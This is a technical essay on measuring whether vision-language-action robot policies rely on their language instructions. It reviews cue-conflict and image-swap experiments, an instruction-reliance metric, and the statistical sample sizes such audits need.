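In perception research, a cue-conflict experiment presents two sources of information that disagree and records which one the subject follows. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, ran such an experiment on OpenVLA-OFT, a seven-billion-parameter VLA model, in a study of 21,350 simulated episodes. They started the arm in the scene for one task and gave it the instruction for another task that was possible in that scene. This design came from *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026). A program then recorded which task the policy completed first, if any.

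On the Goal suite, the policy completed the requested task in 97% of episodes. On the Object suite, it did so in at most 1% and instead completed the scene's usual task in 97% to 100%, even when the requested item was in view. These were separately trained versions of the policy, but a single version trained on all four suites had almost the same success rates on the requested task, 98% on Goal and 0% on Object. The same weights can therefore follow instructions in some scenes but not others, so an audit has to specify which scenes it covers.

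Xie and Alanwar also degraded the instructions. On Goal, the policy completed the requested task 74% of the time when it received only the content words, and 67% of the time when 30% of the words were missing. With random letters or no text, the policy performed one default task, such as turning on the stove, regardless of the request, and its success rate was 10% to 13%. A policy that always performs its default would score 10%, because any fixed default matches the request in 9 of Goal's 90 combinations of a scene's usual task and a different requested task.

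Another VLA model, $\pi_{0.5}$, gave similar results on Goal but not on Object, where it completed the requested task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. Its behaviour clearly depended on the instruction, but often not in a useful way.

These results fit Lian and colleagues' explanation that policies neglect instructions when the scene already predicts the task. *Language2Drive* (2026) suggests the same for driving policies, since the view of the road often predicts what the driver did. But the three suites Xie and Alanwar compared also differ in other ways, and their attempt to induce this neglect failed. They trained a policy on Goal with a coloured square in the corner of every image, one colour per task, so that the image alone identified the task. The policy still followed a conflicting instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a control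 trained without squares. With unreadable instructions, it performed the task that matched the square only 7% to 8% of the time.

Xie and Alanwar think the policy never learned to use the square because the pretrained model could already use the instruction to fit the data. Longer training might have changed this. The result suggests that when either of two cues is sufficient, a model tends to rely on the one it can already use.

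The 97% success rate on Goal shows that the policy uses the sentence to choose a task, but it could do this by treating each sentence as a label for one of ten practised behaviours. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) distinguishes choosing a task from following instructions about how to perform it, such as a correction given along the way. It found that models, even those designed to follow instructions better, are consistently weak at the second.

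### The instruction-reliance measure

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, express a policy's reliance on its instruction as a single number:

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{\text{success with the correct instruction} - \text{success with a wrong one}}{\text{success with the correct instruction}}.$$

Success always means completing the scene's original task. If a policy succeeds 80% of the time with the correct instruction and 60% with a wrong one, its reliance is 25%. The table gives both success rates for three policies, with reliance in brackets.

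| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 100.0, 0.0 (100%) | 76.0, 0.0 (100%) | 97.2, 0.0 (100%) |
| Spatial | 96.8, 74.4 (23%) | 85.6, 2.4 (97%) | 98.8, 72.4 (27%) |
| Object | 98.0, 96.4 (2%) | 87.6, 1.2 (99%) | 98.0, 32.0 (67%) |
| Long | 95.0, 87.0 (8%) | 55.0, 0.0 (100%) | 95.0, 58.0 (39%) |

OpenVLA-OFT is a modified version of OpenVLA trained on the same data, yet their reliance on Object was 2% and 99%. The modified version also receives images from a wrist camera and readings of the arm's position, so the comparison does not show what caused the difference. But it is further evidence that a policy can depend on instructions even when they were redundant in its training data.

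Li and colleagues use a fluent instruction from another task, since a policy given blank text may fail only because it has never seen a blank instruction. The choice of replacement text affects the measured reliance. When Xie and Alanwar gave $\pi_{0.5}$ unreadable instructions on Object, it still succeeded in 62% to 72% of episodes, which would put its reliance at around 30%, less than half of the 67% in the table. For OpenVLA-OFT on Spatial, reliance is higher with unreadable text (about 35%) than with a wrong instruction (23%).

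A fluent wrong instruction can also make a policy fail where it would have succeeded without any instruction, so Li and colleagues treat their measure as an upper bound. The measure also does not record what the policy did instead, so a reliance of 67% on Object does not show that $\pi_{0.5}$ usually follows the instruction there. Xie and Alanwar found almost the same success rate on the scene's usual task, 30% compared with 32%, but the policy performed the instructed task in only 28% of episodes.

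On Long, the wrong instructions always named something missing from the scene, so reliance there measures how well a policy continues when it cannot follow the instruction. Four of the ten wrong instructions on Object also named something missing, but excluding them barely changed the results for OpenVLA-OFT and OpenVLA.

Reliance also helps to interpret paraphrase tests. A policy that ignores its instruction will do equally well on every paraphrase, just as a prompt-blind reward model would pass all the prompt-side tests in *Reward Auditor*. Paraphrases lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success by 10.4 points on Goal and had no clear effect on the other suites, where its reliance was low. They lowered OpenVLA's success by between 16 and 38 points, depending on the suite. Further training on paraphrased instructions removed OpenVLA's loss on Spatial while its reliance stayed at 97%, so it had not become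 robust by ignoring the instruction.

### How many episodes a small reliance requires

From the same starting positions on Object, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 245 of 250 episodes with the correct instruction and 241 with a wrong one. Its reliance was therefore 4/245, or 1.6%. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, an auditor can apply the sign-flipping test from *Reward Auditor* to the pairs of episodes. Pairs with the same outcome under both instructions do not affect the result because their difference is zero.

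In the split most favourable to finding an effect, four starting positions led to success only with the correct instruction, and none led to success only with the wrong one. If the instruction made no difference, all four would favour the correct instruction in one of $2^4 = 16$ equally likely patterns, so the one-sided p-value is 0.0625. Any other split that fits the totals gives a larger p-value, up to 0.21 if nine pairs favour the correct instruction and five favour the wrong one. The test therefore cannot reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level with these totals.

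On Spatial, the same policy succeeded in 242 episodes with the correct instruction and 186 with a wrong one. Even in the least favourable split, where 64 pairs succeeded only with the correct instruction and 8 only with the wrong one, the p-value is below one in a billion.

A policy that ignored its instruction would still produce some pairs with different outcomes. When Li and colleagues ran one version of OpenVLA-OFT twice from the same 500 starting positions, 21 outcomes changed (4.2%), because the processor's rounding varied with its workload. If $q$ is the share of pairs with different outcomes and $\delta$ is the true drop in success, the standard error of the observed drop over $n$ pairs is about $\sqrt{q/n}$. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, $\delta$ has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

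$$n \approx \frac{7.8\,q}{\delta^2}.$$

With $q = 0.042$, detecting a drop of 2.6 percentage points requires about 490 pairs, consistent with Li and colleagues' calculation for 500 pairs. Detecting the observed drop of 1.6 points would require about 1,300 pairs, and detecting a drop of one point about 3,300. At six seconds per simulated episode, the speed Xie and Alanwar report, 3,300 pairs (6,600 episodes) would take 11 hours on one processor. The same number would take 110 hours on a real robot that needs a minute per trial.

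Success is also a coarse measure, because an arm may start towards the wrong item, correct itself and still succeed. *When Vision Overrides Language* therefore also records whether the gripper touches the requested object, even if the policy fails to complete the task. An auditor could also use the maximum mean discrepancy to compare entire movements under two instructions. This would detect smaller reactions to the wording, but it would not show whether the policy followed the instructions.

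### Reacting to an instruction without following it

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested two VLA models and two related policies, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict future camera images. In LIBERO's Object scenes, they asked for a different item that was visible and within reach. They also ran the original tasks with the instructions replaced by sentences made from random words, similar to "a frog and a wrench are placed on the pillow". The table gives percentages of episodes.

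| Policy | Went for the old item | Went for the requested item | Success, correct instruction | Success, random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 86.5 | 13.0 | 98.2 | 64.9 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.5 | 1.3 | 98.5 | 52.8 |
| FastWAM | 98.3 | 0.5 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 96.3 | 1.8 | 99.6 | 49.2 |

On real robots, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7 went for the old item in 81% and 94% of trials.

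A test of whether GR00T's success depends on its instruction would easily reject independence. Random sentences lower its success rate from 98.5% to 52.8%, a drop that would give a p-value far below 0.001 with only 50 episodes per condition. That rejection would be correct, but when the instruction names a different item, the policy goes for that item just 1.3% of the time. A test for correct use should measure whether the arm goes for an item more often when the instruction names it, and by how much.

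Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the internal activity of $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T encodes the requested item. They averaged each network's activity over the words of the instruction and trained a linear probe to predict which item the instruction named. The probe was right almost every time, so the policies had not lost this information. This is a weak finding, because the probe read the positions where the item's name had entered the network, and it would succeed even if the network only copied its input forward. Probing the activity that produces the movements would better test whether the information gets that far.

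Jiang and colleagues came closer to this by decoding a provisional movement at each layer and comparing it with the movement under the original instruction. In all four policies, random sentences generally changed these movements most, followed by the names of other items in the scene. The measurements come from one successful episode per policy and give only the size of each change. The researchers acknowledge that a large change need not be towards the requested item.

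In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether such information affects movement by keeping the instruction but swapping the requested item with another one in the scene. Five of their six VLA models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the item's old place, on the wrong object. The sixth, $\pi_{0.5}$, also usually went to the old place but reached the moved item in 42 of 200 episodes. When it processed the item's name, it also gave more weight to the part of the image where the item now was.

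The instruction can affect $\pi_{0.5}$'s movements by two routes. The part of the network that produces movements can read the words directly, or it can read image regions that have already been combined with the words. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route separately and counted successful reaches under a stricter rule, by which the unmodified policy succeeded in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The policy was therefore using the item's new location, but the direct route usually sent the arm to the old one. Blocking the direct route made almost no difference in the original scenes, where the policy still reached the item in 199 of 200 episodes.

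When researchers strengthened the image route and suppressed the direct one, without retraining, $\pi_{0.5}$'s success with moved items rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. This is better evidence about how the policy works than a probe can give, because the researchers changed the information flow and the behaviour changed as a result.

A similar failure appeared years ago in the video game CoinRun. Researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

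Results differ on what $\pi_{0.5}$ does when the scene stays the same but the instruction names another item. Jiang and colleagues found that it mostly went for the old item. Zhang and colleagues found that it mostly went to the place where the newly requested item had stood in training. Xie and Alanwar found a nearly even split between the old and the new task, with many episodes completing neither. The studies used different scene pairs, sometimes different trained versions of the policy, and different measures. When the arm goes to a remembered place and picks up whatever is there, one study may count this as a choice of place and another as a choice of object.

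### Keeping the instruction and changing the image

Lin and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, keeping the instruction fixed and changing the image. They trained a small VLA model on short movements such as "transport the object horizontally to the left", for which the right direction is easy to check. They compared its predicted movements under four kinds of image, with 100 cases of each. The last column is the average cosine similarity between the predicted and demonstrated movements, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

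| Image | Moved in the instructed direction | Similarity to the demonstrated movement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 0.95 |
| Removed | 63% | 0.16 |
| Same scene, but not matched to the instruction | 66% | 0.37 |
| From a movement in the opposite direction | 35% | 0.03 |

A policy that used only the instruction would score 98% in every row. One that used only the image should score about 2% in the last row, if images reveal the direction that reliably. The observed 35% is clearly below the 50% expected by chance (p ≈ 0.004), so the policy usually followed the image, but something else favored the opposite direction. That may have been the instruction or the arm's recorded position, which Lin and colleagues kept fixed. The position could indicate the direction because an arm high above the table is probably more likely to have to move down. Reversing the instruction while keeping the image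 and position fixed would distinguish these explanations.

Removing the images has the same weakness as blanking the instruction, because the policy had never trained without images. Testing with opposing images is more informative, because the policy had trained on images of that kind. But those images had always agreed with their instructions, so the policy had no training in which to follow when the two conflict.

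To address this, Lin and colleagues pretrain policies on instructions and movements without images. Mixing this with ordinary training raised average success by up to 17.8 percentage points in simulation and 45 on real robots, compared with no pretraining. As with LangForce, higher success alone does not show that a policy uses language better.

### Repeated time steps

The movements in a robot episode depend on each other, so 100 of them do not supply 100 independent observations. If every two movements within an episode have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average over $m$ movements is

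$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

times what it would be if they were independent. With 100 movements and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 50.5. Suppose an analyst compares average movements under two instructions, using 16 episodes and treating all 1,600 movements as independent. The standard error will be about seven times too small, and a test at the 5% level will give a false alarm about 78% of the time. Shuffling the instruction labels between whole episodes avoids this.

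Episodes also differ in length, because a LIBERO episode ends as soon as the arm succeeds, while a failed one runs until the time limit. In Li and colleagues' data for OpenVLA-OFT on Spatial, successful episodes had a median of 13 planning steps and failed ones 28, and the number of steps alone identified the failures perfectly. One candidate warning signal for failure had an area under the ROC curve of 1.000 when they computed it over whole episodes. Over the first five steps, which every episode reached, it was 0.539, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. A test that pools movements under correct and wrong instructions has the same problem, because wrong instructions cause more failures and each failure contributes more movements.

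An auditor might instead test, at each step, whether the movement depends on the instruction, conditional on the current image. This can understate the instruction's effect, because the instruction also affects the image through earlier movements. Suppose an arm uses the instruction only to choose its first movement, left or right, and then continues towards the nearest object. From the second step on, the image shows which way the arm went, so the instruction adds no information about the next movement. In a 100-step episode, the test would find dependence only at the first step, although the instruction determined the whole episode.

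At the first step, the image is the same whatever the instruction, so differences in the image can't affect the comparison. For later steps, an experimenter can replay a recorded moment with different instructions and compare the predicted movements without carrying them out, as Jiang and colleagues did. This measures only the immediate reaction, so finding out where the arm ends up still requires complete episodes.

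Episodes from the same task can also be related, and Li and colleagues' 250 episodes per suite come from only ten tasks. When they resampled tasks as well as episodes, the 95% interval for OpenVLA's loss from paraphrases on Spatial widened from 31–45 points to 22–53. On Object, the four successes that OpenVLA-OFT lost under wrong instructions came from two or three tasks, so a test that flips signs for whole tasks could not give a one-sided p-value below 1/8. Testing more starting positions in the same ten tasks would provide little evidence about other tasks, so an auditor who wants a general conclusion needs more tasks and more wrong instructions.
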